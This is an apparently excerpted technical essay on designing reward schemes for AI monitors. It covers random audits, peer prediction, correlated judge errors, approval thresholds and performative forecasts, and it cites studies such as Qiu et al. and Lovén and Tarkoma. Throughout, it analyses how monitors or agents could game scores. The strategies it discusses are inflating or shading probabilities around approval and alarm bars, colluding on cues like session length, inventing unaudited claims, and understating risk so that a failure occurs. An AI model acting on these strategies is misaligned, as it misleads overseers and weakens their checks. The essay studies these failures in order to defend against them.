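Suppose the grader checks each claim with probability *a*, and draws the claims to check only after the monitor has filed its report. An audited claim that would normally earn a score *S* earns *S*/*a*, and an unaudited claim earns 0. The expected score is

*a* × *S*/*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0 = *S*,

the same as if the grader had checked everything. This holds whatever probability the monitor states, so a proper scoring rule stays proper.

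The drawback is a noisier score, whose variance rises from E[*S*²] − E[*S*]² to E[*S*²]/*a* − E[*S*]², where E is the average over all cases. The table shows the increase for report C, the 70% claim that the agent changed the expected value, scored against a base rate of 2%.

| | Every claim checked | 10% of claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and true | 3.56 (70% of the time) | 35.6 (7%) |
| Checked and false | −1.18 (30%) | −11.8 (3%) |
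| Not checked | n/a | 0 (90%) |
| Expected score | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 9.4 |

The variance is about 19 times as large, so the developer needs 19 times as many reports, and nearly twice as many checks, to measure the monitor's average score as precisely. Averaging over only the audited claims, without dividing, avoids the extra checks, but the division matters when audit rates differ. If a grader checks half of the serious accusations and 5% of the minor remarks, dividing their scores by 0.5 and 0.05 keeps both on the same scale.

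Dividing the score by the audit rate *a* also preserves the monitor's incentive to do the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied students who grade each other's essays while teaching assistants re-mark a random few. A student gets a score for agreeing with the assistant, or a fixed reward if nobody checks. Careful reading is worthwhile only if the points it gains on a checked essay, multiplied by the share of essays checked, at least equal the effort of reading, measured in points. If the effort is equivalent to 0.5 points and reading gains 2 points on a checked essay, the assistants must check at least a quarter of the essays. With the score divided by *a*, reading would gain 2 points on average at any audit rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, note that a few checks are enough if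 the penalties are harsh enough, but that most real schemes can't fine people. A developer can give a model negative rewards, though rare and very large ones could make training unstable.

### Claims that audits miss

If the sample of claims to audit is drawn after the monitor reports, the monitor can't see which claims will be checked, but training can still teach it which kinds usually are. If investigators check only claims about files, because those are quick to check, a false claim about the agent's motive is never penalized. Dividing by the audit rate can't correct this, because the rate for such claims is 0. If another part of the reward favours impressive reports, the monitor can raise its score by inventing claims about motives. If the grader instead deducts a little for each claim, the monitor scores best by omitting all claims about motives, including the useful ones.

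Audits also distort the score when true and false accusations are not equally likely to get a verdict. Suppose investigators can confirm half of the true accusations but can clear the agent in only a tenth of the false ones, and they drop the remaining cases. A monitor that is 70% confident then expects its accusation to be confirmed 35% of the time and refuted 3% of the time, so under the log score it does best by stating 35/38, or about 92%. The grader could correct for this by dividing the scores for confirmed accusations by 0.5 and those for refuted ones by 0.1, but it would have to know both rates, and it is hard to learn how many false accusations go unrefuted.

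### Predicting another overseer's report

Peer prediction scores an overseer's report without knowing the truth, by how well the report helps to predict what another overseer says about the same case. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the original scheme in 2005, and Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) describe it in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. In this scheme, the grader turns the first overseer's report into a forecast of the second's, then applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast.

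Suppose two monitors read the same sessions separately and label each session "tampered" or "clean". When both are honest, they both say "clean" in 40% of sessions and both say "tampered" in 30%. Only the first says "tampered" in 15%, and only the second does in the other 15%. If the first says "tampered", the grader forecasts a 0.30/0.45 = 67% chance that the second will too. If the first says "clean", the grader forecasts a 0.15/0.55 = 27% chance that the second will say "tampered".

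If the first monitor has found tampering and reports it, its expected Brier score is 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22 (lower is better). If it reports "clean" instead, the forecast is wrong by a further 39 percentage points and the expected score is 0.38. If it has found nothing, its expected score is 0.20 for reporting "clean" and 0.35 for reporting tampering. Each monitor therefore gets its best expected score by reporting honestly, provided the other is honest.

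The monitors can also score well by ignoring the sessions. If both always say "clean", the grader still forecasts a 27% chance of "tampered" each time, and each monitor scores 0.27² = 0.07, where lower is better. Honest monitors average 0.21. Neither monitor gains by deviating alone, since a lone report of tampering would score 0.44. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium. Kong and colleagues show that for yes-or-no reports, a carefully chosen and slightly modified rule can give honest reporting the best score, but the grader has to know in advance how the honest reports are related.

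The danger has also shown up in an experiment that Kong and colleagues describe, where online workers told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, which favored the flat fee, and other experiments did find honest reporting under peer prediction.

### Comparing reports across sessions

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used several tasks at once to remove the reward for always giving the same report. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends their method and supplies the probabilities used in the example above. Both monitors earn 1 point if they agree about a session they have both read. They lose 1 point if the first monitor's verdict on a second session matches the other's verdict on a third. The monitors must not know which sessions are used for the reward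 and which for the penalty.

Honest monitors agree about the same session 70% of the time. On two different sessions they agree by chance 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time, so they earn 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 on average. Monitors that always report "clean" agree every time, whether the sessions are the same or different, so they earn 0. A monitor that writes "Some actions may warrant attention" about every session would also earn 0, even if its partner were honest.

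With more than two possible answers, this payment can reward coarser reports. If reviewers grade faults from 1 to 5, one reviewer's 1 makes another's 2 more likely, and both gain by writing 1 whenever they mean 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given each other. The condition that rules out this merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their version rewards any pair of reports that occurs together more often than expected by chance. Under it, reviewers can't earn more by merging grades than by reporting honestly, though they may earn the same.

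That version requires knowing which reports tend to go together. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that without this knowledge, no useful score of this kind exists for a fixed set of three or fewer shared tasks. With four or five tasks and yes-or-no reports, exactly one score works, apart from changes of scale. To compute it for four sessions, the grader splits them into two pairs. For each pair, it multiplies the number of joint "clean" verdicts by the number of joint "tampered" verdicts, then subtracts the product of the counts of the two kinds of disagreement. The score is the product of the two pairs' results. Giving the same verdict every time makes every product 0, so it scores 0. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used this score to reward language models that judged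 another model's answers, which improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over earlier methods.

None of these scores measures whether the overseers agree for the right reason. Gao and colleagues point out that students who grade essays by length or spelling can reach excellent agreement with no effort. Suppose half of all sessions are long, and both monitors say "tampered" about exactly those. They agree every time about the same session and half the time about different ones, so they earn 0.5, compared with 0.195 for honest reading. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the participants' reports, and designed without knowing how those reports are related, can guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward. Adding any such scheme they knew of to random checks never reduced the number of checks needed to make honesty the most rewarding choice.

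Xu and colleagues dispute the broader conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They cite simulations in which peer prediction responded to workers' effort about as well as checking 20% of the tasks. But they assume that workers truthfully report what they see, which rules out workers coordinating on an easily observed cue. Such coordination is probably the larger risk for an overseer in training, because reinforcement learning will lead it to a shortcut like session length if that scores better than reading the log.

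### Peer prediction with language models

In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction for evaluating and training language models. Each round has three roles. The source is the model under evaluation, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a model, possibly a very weak one, that predicts the target's answer. The source earns

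log *P*(target's answer | source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer),

where both probabilities come from the expert. The models take turns as source and target, and a model's final score is its average as source.

Applied to monitors, this method would give report A a score near zero, because the report hardly helps predict what a second monitor will write. If report C raised the expert's probability for the second monitor's account from 2% to 60%, it would score log 30 = 3.4. If every monitor wrote report A, an expert that already expected its wording would give it no credit, but one that didn't might assign the second copy a much higher probability after reading the first, and would then reward the shared boilerplate.

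Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy on questions from 85 subjects, and worked better than using either SmolLM-135M or a 7-billion-parameter model to judge answer quality.

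Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest from deceptive answers. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on the source, and a misleading source does more harm. The same pattern appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to.

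Results on plain correctness were less favourable. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right, for answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
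| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, higher-scoring answers were slightly more likely to be wrong, and the largest judge beat every version of peer prediction. A developer with a capable and trusted judge should therefore use it rather than peer prediction. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

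The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across areas of mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored better when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. All of these tests used exam-style questions and models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unknown how the method would handle reports on an agent's conduct.

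### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Overseers can share an error without colluding. Suppose most monitors have learned to accept code that hard-codes the expected answer for one test input as a legitimate fix. A monitor that correctly calls this cheating will disagree with its peers whenever such code appears, and lose a point each time. Comparing across sessions doesn't help, because the shared error appears in some sessions and not others, just as a true finding would. Training on the score would teach the better monitor to make the same mistake as its peers.

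Current models share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and overlapping training data is one likely cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel carried as much information as about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). The panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for equally accurate independent judges.

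Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two overseers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the shared rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two monitors each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 9.8% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces these shared errors only to 8.2%, while halving both monitors' error rates reduces them to 4.2%. Measurements on 15 open models are consistent with this. For one kind of classifier that reads the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8%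 to 8.9%. For another kind of classifier, shared errors rose slightly.

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces the second overseer with reruns of the first. The grader runs the monitor again on the same session and gives a score of −1 if the verdict changes. Otherwise, the grader runs it on fresh sessions until the same verdict appears, and the score is the number of fresh sessions minus 1. A monitor that always gives the same report matches on the first fresh session and scores 0. A finding that the monitor makes in 2% of sessions, and repeats 90% of the time on this one, scores 0.9/0.02 − 1 = 44 on average. This strongly rewards specific reports, but a rerun shares all of the monitor's systematic errors, so a monitor that consistently mistakes one harmless edit for tampering would score as if it were right.

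Some errors that models share can be detected without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "the agent changed the expected value" and "the agent left the expected value alone". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text verdicts, depending on the dataset. In all the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer if the truth is unknown.

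Two activation classifiers disagreed on only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors. A developer who audits only the claims on which overseers disagree, to save money, would miss the other 60%, so the random sample has to include claims that every overseer accepts.

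## When the report also decides what happens next

So far, the overseer's only incentive has been its score. But people also act on its reports. A high enough reported probability may stop an agent, send a session to a reviewer or let a change go live, and the overseer may gain or lose from that decision. It then has two incentives, and a proper scoring rule controls only the one that comes from the score.

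### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor planning a civic ceremony in a park. She asks the weather forecaster for the chance of rain, and will rent a banquet hall instead if that chance is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

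Suppose the threshold is 40%, the mayor pays the forecaster by the Brier score, and the kickback is worth 0.01 in the same units. Misstating a probability by *d* costs him *d*² on average, so if he believes 35%, he loses only 0.0025 by saying 40%. He will say 40% whenever he believes the probability is between 30% and 40%, and the mayor will rent the hall on days when she should have used the park.

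Strict properness doesn't prevent this, because moving the report one percentage point away from the true belief lowers the expected score by only 0.0001. If a second payment rises by *s* for each unit added to the report, adding *d* gains *sd* and loses *d*², so the best lie is *d* = *s*/2, which is above zero however small *s* is. A payment that rises in a straight line does the least damage. A bonus of 0.1 times the stated probability would raise almost every report by 5 points, and a reader who knew about the bonus could subtract them. A threshold raises only some reports. Everyone who believes something between 30% and 40% says 40%, so the mayor can't work out what any of them believed.

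Boutilier proves that the forecaster will be honest only if his pay is a proper score minus his stake in the decision the mayor makes. Here she would deduct 0.01 whenever she rents the hall, which cancels the kickback. He doesn't need to know her threshold in advance, as long as he trusts her to make the deduction. If she knows his stake in each decision only to within a range of width *δ*, and always deducts the midpoint, he can gain at most *δ* by lying. Under the Brier score, this means he can misstate the probability by at most √*δ*, or 10 percentage points when *δ* is 0.01. Keeping the threshold secret also reduces the temptation to lie, but a forecaster who roughly knows the threshold will still shade his report.

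### Where to put an approval bar

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies Boutilier's model to AI agents that ask to act without human review. The agent reports its chance of success, and a developer approves the action if the number is high enough. The paper assumes the developer can't make Boutilier's deduction, because the scoring rule was fixed earlier, for example in training, and the developer can't penalize the agent for being approved. The developer controls only the approval rule.

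Suppose the developer gains 1 from a success, loses 1.5 from a failure and gets 0 from refusing. The developer breaks even at a 0.6 chance of success, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. The agent's reward includes its Brier score and an extra 0.04 if the developer approves. The agent will therefore overstate the chance of success by up to 0.2 to get approval, because overstating it by 0.2 lowers the agent's expected Brier reward by 0.2² = 0.04.

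A bar at 0.6 would let in agents with a chance as low as 0.4. The bar should be at 0.8, because an agent with a chance of exactly 0.6 would then lose (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 by falsely reporting 0.8, which equals the value of approval.

| Agent's honest chance | Bar at 0.6: report and result | Bar at 0.8: report and result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35, refused | 0.35, refused |
| 0.45 | 0.60, approved | 0.45, refused |
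| 0.55 | 0.60, approved | 0.55, refused |
| 0.65 | 0.65, approved | 0.80, approved |
| 0.85 | 0.85, approved | 0.85, approved |

At the higher bar, the agent at 0.55 would lose 0.25² = 0.0625 by claiming 0.8, which is more than approval is worth, so it reports honestly and the developer refuses. The agent at 0.65 would lose only 0.15² = 0.0225, so it inflates its report and is approved, as it should be. The developer makes the same decisions it would make if every agent reported honestly. The position of the bar depends on the break-even point, the prize and the scoring rule, but not on how many good and bad agents apply.

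The developer could avoid most of the inflation with a gentler rule, such as approving with a probability equal to the report. Agents would then inflate their reports by only 0.02. But the rule would barely separate the agent at 0.55, approved 57% of the time, from the one at 0.65, approved 67% of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule can be the best one, provided the prize isn't too large, so the developer's best rule causes the miscalibration.

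This is harmless if the developer uses the number only to approve or refuse. Anyone else who reads "80%" will be misled, because agents with chances anywhere from 60% to 80% all report it. If those chances are spread evenly over that range, about 70% of the claims reported at exactly 80% will come true. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a triage score that a clinician also reads.

### The size of the prize and the steepness of the rule

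The bar can't go above 1, so under the Brier score the prize must be at most (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If approval were worth 0.25, agents with a chance of 0.5 would claim certainty, and even a bar at 1 would let them in. The developer could then approve claims of certainty only 64% of the time. This cuts the expected prize to 0.16, so only agents above 0.6 gain from lying, but the developer also refuses good agents 36% of the time. The log score has no such limit, since the penalty for a false claim of certainty is infinite. Under the log score, with a break-even point of 0.6 and a prize of 0.04 in log-score units, the bar should be about 0.73. A developer who left it at 0.8 would turn away agents with chances between 0.60 and about 0.68.

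The probability of approval can rise gradually instead of jumping at a cut-off, but under the Brier score its slope must reach 2 divided by the largest inflation, here 2/0.2 = 10. A line that rises from no approval at 0.7 to certain approval at 0.8 is just steep enough and sorts the agents perfectly. A line from 0.6 to 0.8 has a slope of only 5, so it doesn't sort them perfectly. An agent at 0.57 reports 0.67 and gets approval 35% of the time, while one at 0.65 reports 0.75 and gets it 75% of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma show that for slopes just below the required one, the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, so a slightly shallow rule does little harm.

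The weak point is that the developer has to estimate how much approval is worth to an agent. If it is worth 0.09, a bar at 0.8 admits agents whose true confidence is 0.5 or higher, and if it is worth 0.01, the same bar turns away everyone below 0.7. The model also scores every report, though in practice nobody may ever learn whether a refused action would have succeeded. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, note that earlier work on forecasts that drive decisions solved a similar problem by giving every decision some chance of being taken and correcting the scores for those chances, much like the random audits in the previous section. That restores honesty when the score is the forecaster's only reward, but it doesn't remove an agent's own interest in approval.

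### A test with a language model

Lovén, Do and colleagues also let the agent choose its action. They prove that if some tasks are too hard for an honest confidence report to reach the threshold for acting without permission, no agent can always choose the most useful action, report its confidence honestly and act without permission. It can do any two of these. An agent that gives up usefulness picks a safer action that it can honestly rate above the threshold, much as a monitor can switch to an easier claim.

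They tested the effect of an approval prize on Qwen2.5-7B with 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model answered each question up to 32 times. They measured its confidence in each answer by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens, because its stated confidence had proved useless. A program that knew the correct answers then picked one answer per question, using the Brier score plus a prize for reaching the approval threshold.

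Without a prize, picking the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier score, from about 0.55 for the first answer to 0.27. With the largest prize, the score was about 0.39, which is 41% worse than with no prize but still better than without selection. Answers also clustered just above the bar, as the theory predicts. On questions where the model's accuracy was below a bar of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of the first answers. Picking answers at random did not produce this clustering.

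This is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest prize was 4, and a Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so any answer above the bar beat any answer below it. The experiment confirms what selection on such a payoff does, but it doesn't show that a model in training learns to inflate, because Lovén and colleagues didn't train the model.

Detecting inflated reports from outcomes is slow. By their formula, detecting that reports are 10 points too high, with error rates of at most 5%, takes up to about 600 outcomes, and halving the inflation quadruples that number. Their more practical remedy is to have a separate critic state the probability instead of the agent. The critic sees the same evidence and is rewarded in training only for accuracy. The bar can then be set at the break-even point. This works only if the critic has as much information about the action as the agent does, and even small errors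 in its estimates will let through some bad actions near the bar.

### Monitors that pay for their alarms

That critic is already a kind of overseer, but Lovén and Tarkoma model an agent that seeks permission for itself. Extending their model to monitors takes only a little more arithmetic, though nobody in this literature seems to have tested the result.

Suppose a monitor is trained with a quadratic scoring rule to state the probability that a session contains misconduct, and human review is worthwhile at 25% or more. The developer wants fewer wasted reviews, so training also deducts 0.01 from the monitor's reward for each alarm. If the alarm threshold is 25%, a monitor that believes the probability is 33% gains by reporting just under 25%, which lowers its expected score by about 0.08² = 0.0064 but avoids the 0.01 deduction. Sessions with probabilities from 25% up to 35% therefore escape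 review. Lowering the threshold to 15% fixes this. A monitor that believes 28% would now lose about 0.017 by reporting just under 15%, so it reports honestly. One that believes 22% would still gain by understating, but that session doesn't need review.

A monitor that gets a bonus for catches has the opposite incentive. If each confirmed catch earns 0.04, a monitor that puts the probability at 20% expects to gain 0.008 by raising an alarm, while inflating its report to 25% lowers its expected score by only 0.0025. The threshold should then rise to 35%, because a monitor that believes 25% would expect to gain 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 from the bonus, the same amount it loses by overstating the probability by ten points. The same distortions could affect the suspicion scores that many monitors give if a cut-off decides which sessions someone reads.

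Shading is especially hard to correct when misconduct is rare but serious, because the Brier score barely penalizes reporting a low probability as zero. Suppose a review is worthwhile at 2%. A monitor that estimates 2% but reports 0% loses only 0.02² = 0.0004 in expected score, so no threshold can offset an alarm cost above that. Under the log score, a threshold of about 0.6% can offset an alarm cost of 0.01, but an operator would have to trust the monitor to distinguish such small probabilities.

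A simpler solution is to leave the cost of reviews out of the monitor's reward. The monitor is then rewarded for accurate probabilities, and the operator accounts for the cost when setting the threshold. It may be hard to exclude the cost completely. If the people who rate the monitor's reports dislike unnecessary alarms, they will unintentionally add the cost back into the reward through their ratings.

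### Warnings that change the outcome

A report can also affect whether its own prediction comes true. Suppose a monitor is 90% sure that a piece of code will fail after release unless it is repaired, and engineers repair any code with a stated risk of at least 60%. If the monitor reports 90%, the engineers fix the fault, the code works, and the monitor gets a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better. If it reports 59%, nobody repairs the code, and its expected score is 0.19. The monitor therefore gets a better expected score by understating the risk, even though its accurate warning would have prevented a likely failure.

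*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies forecasts that influence events in this way. In one version, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as when a prediction of inflation makes people buy early and pushes prices up. In another, extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards 50%, as when people don't bother to vote because their candidate seems certain to win. Chan adds audits, which a forecaster is more likely to fail the further the forecast is from the original probability. In both versions, whatever the penalty for failing, no strictly proper rule makes honesty the best choice unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

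The size of the lie is easy to calculate for the first version under the Brier score. If the probability moves a fraction *α* of the way to the forecast, the best forecast for an original probability *p* is

*p* + *α*(2*p* − 1)/(*k* + 2 − 4*α*),

where the expected audit penalty is *k*/2 times the squared distance between the forecast and *p*. (The formula applies when *k* is greater than 4*α* − 2, and forecasts can't go beyond 0% or 100%.) With *p* = 70%, *α* = 0.2 and no audits, the forecaster should say 76.7%, which makes the event a little more likely and easier to predict. Audits with *k* = 6 reduce this to 71.1%. If the outcome moves at least halfway and there are no audits, the best forecast is certainty.

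Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on the audits alone, so that the forecaster has nothing to gain from steering events. But an auditor would have to know what probability the forecaster should have stated, and the purpose of the forecast is usually to find that probability. Chan also notes that it's unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. A developer can subtract reward in training, but the auditor would still need to know the right probability.

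Most of a monitor's claims concern the past, so its report can't change whether they are true. For example, the agent either changed the expected value in `test_total.py` or didn't, whatever the monitor says. For predictions, a developer could withhold a random share of the reports from the engineers during testing and score only those, since a warning that nobody reads can't change the outcome. This is safe only where failures do no harm. A monitor that can also act poses a cruder risk, because it could make a prediction "and then make it happen", in the words of a list on LessWrong.

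The outcome can also change how much a report counts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes this problem in Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question stayed open. In the paper's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, which would close the question. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves to no. The early forecast makes up the whole average if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The early forecast with the best expected score is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. A monitor that gives a running probability of misconduct would have the same incentive to overstate it if the first violation ended the session. Dividing the monitor's total score by the planned length of the session instead of its actual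 length would remove that incentive.

### Contests that pay only the top few

Even a proper score stops rewarding honesty when the prize depends on rank. Suppose 31 forecasters compete on one question and all believe there is a 70% chance the answer is yes. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a 1 in 31 chance of winning a single prize. If one says 100% instead, that forecaster wins outright 70% of the time, even though their average score gets worse.

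Longer contests weaken this incentive. With five independent questions like that one, the forecaster who always claims certainty beats the honest ones only if all five answers are yes, which happens 17% of the time. With 20 questions, that forecaster wins about 4% of the time, hardly better than the 3% chance of winning from reporting honestly and tying with the others.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a more realistic contest, with 30 rivals of varying skill and questions about quantities. They added a perfect forecaster, who knew the exact distribution each answer would come from. In a five-question contest, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by forecasting honestly. Luck alone would give 3 in 31, or 9.7%, so such a short contest is a poor test of skill. Distorting one forecast raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These are the best results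 from a search over many distortions, so they probably overstate the gain slightly. In contests with more than about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

A developer runs a similar contest by testing many versions of a monitor on a few dozen sessions and deploying the one with the best score. Even if no version is trying to win, this selection will favour those that exaggerated and got lucky, especially when only a handful of the sessions contain misconduct. Testing on more sessions reduces this effect.

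Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their forecasts, because rivals can use the explanations. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, particularly in tournaments with cash prizes. Overseers that compete for a reward while reading each other's reports would have the same reason to state a probability and leave out the evidence, which human reviewers need most.
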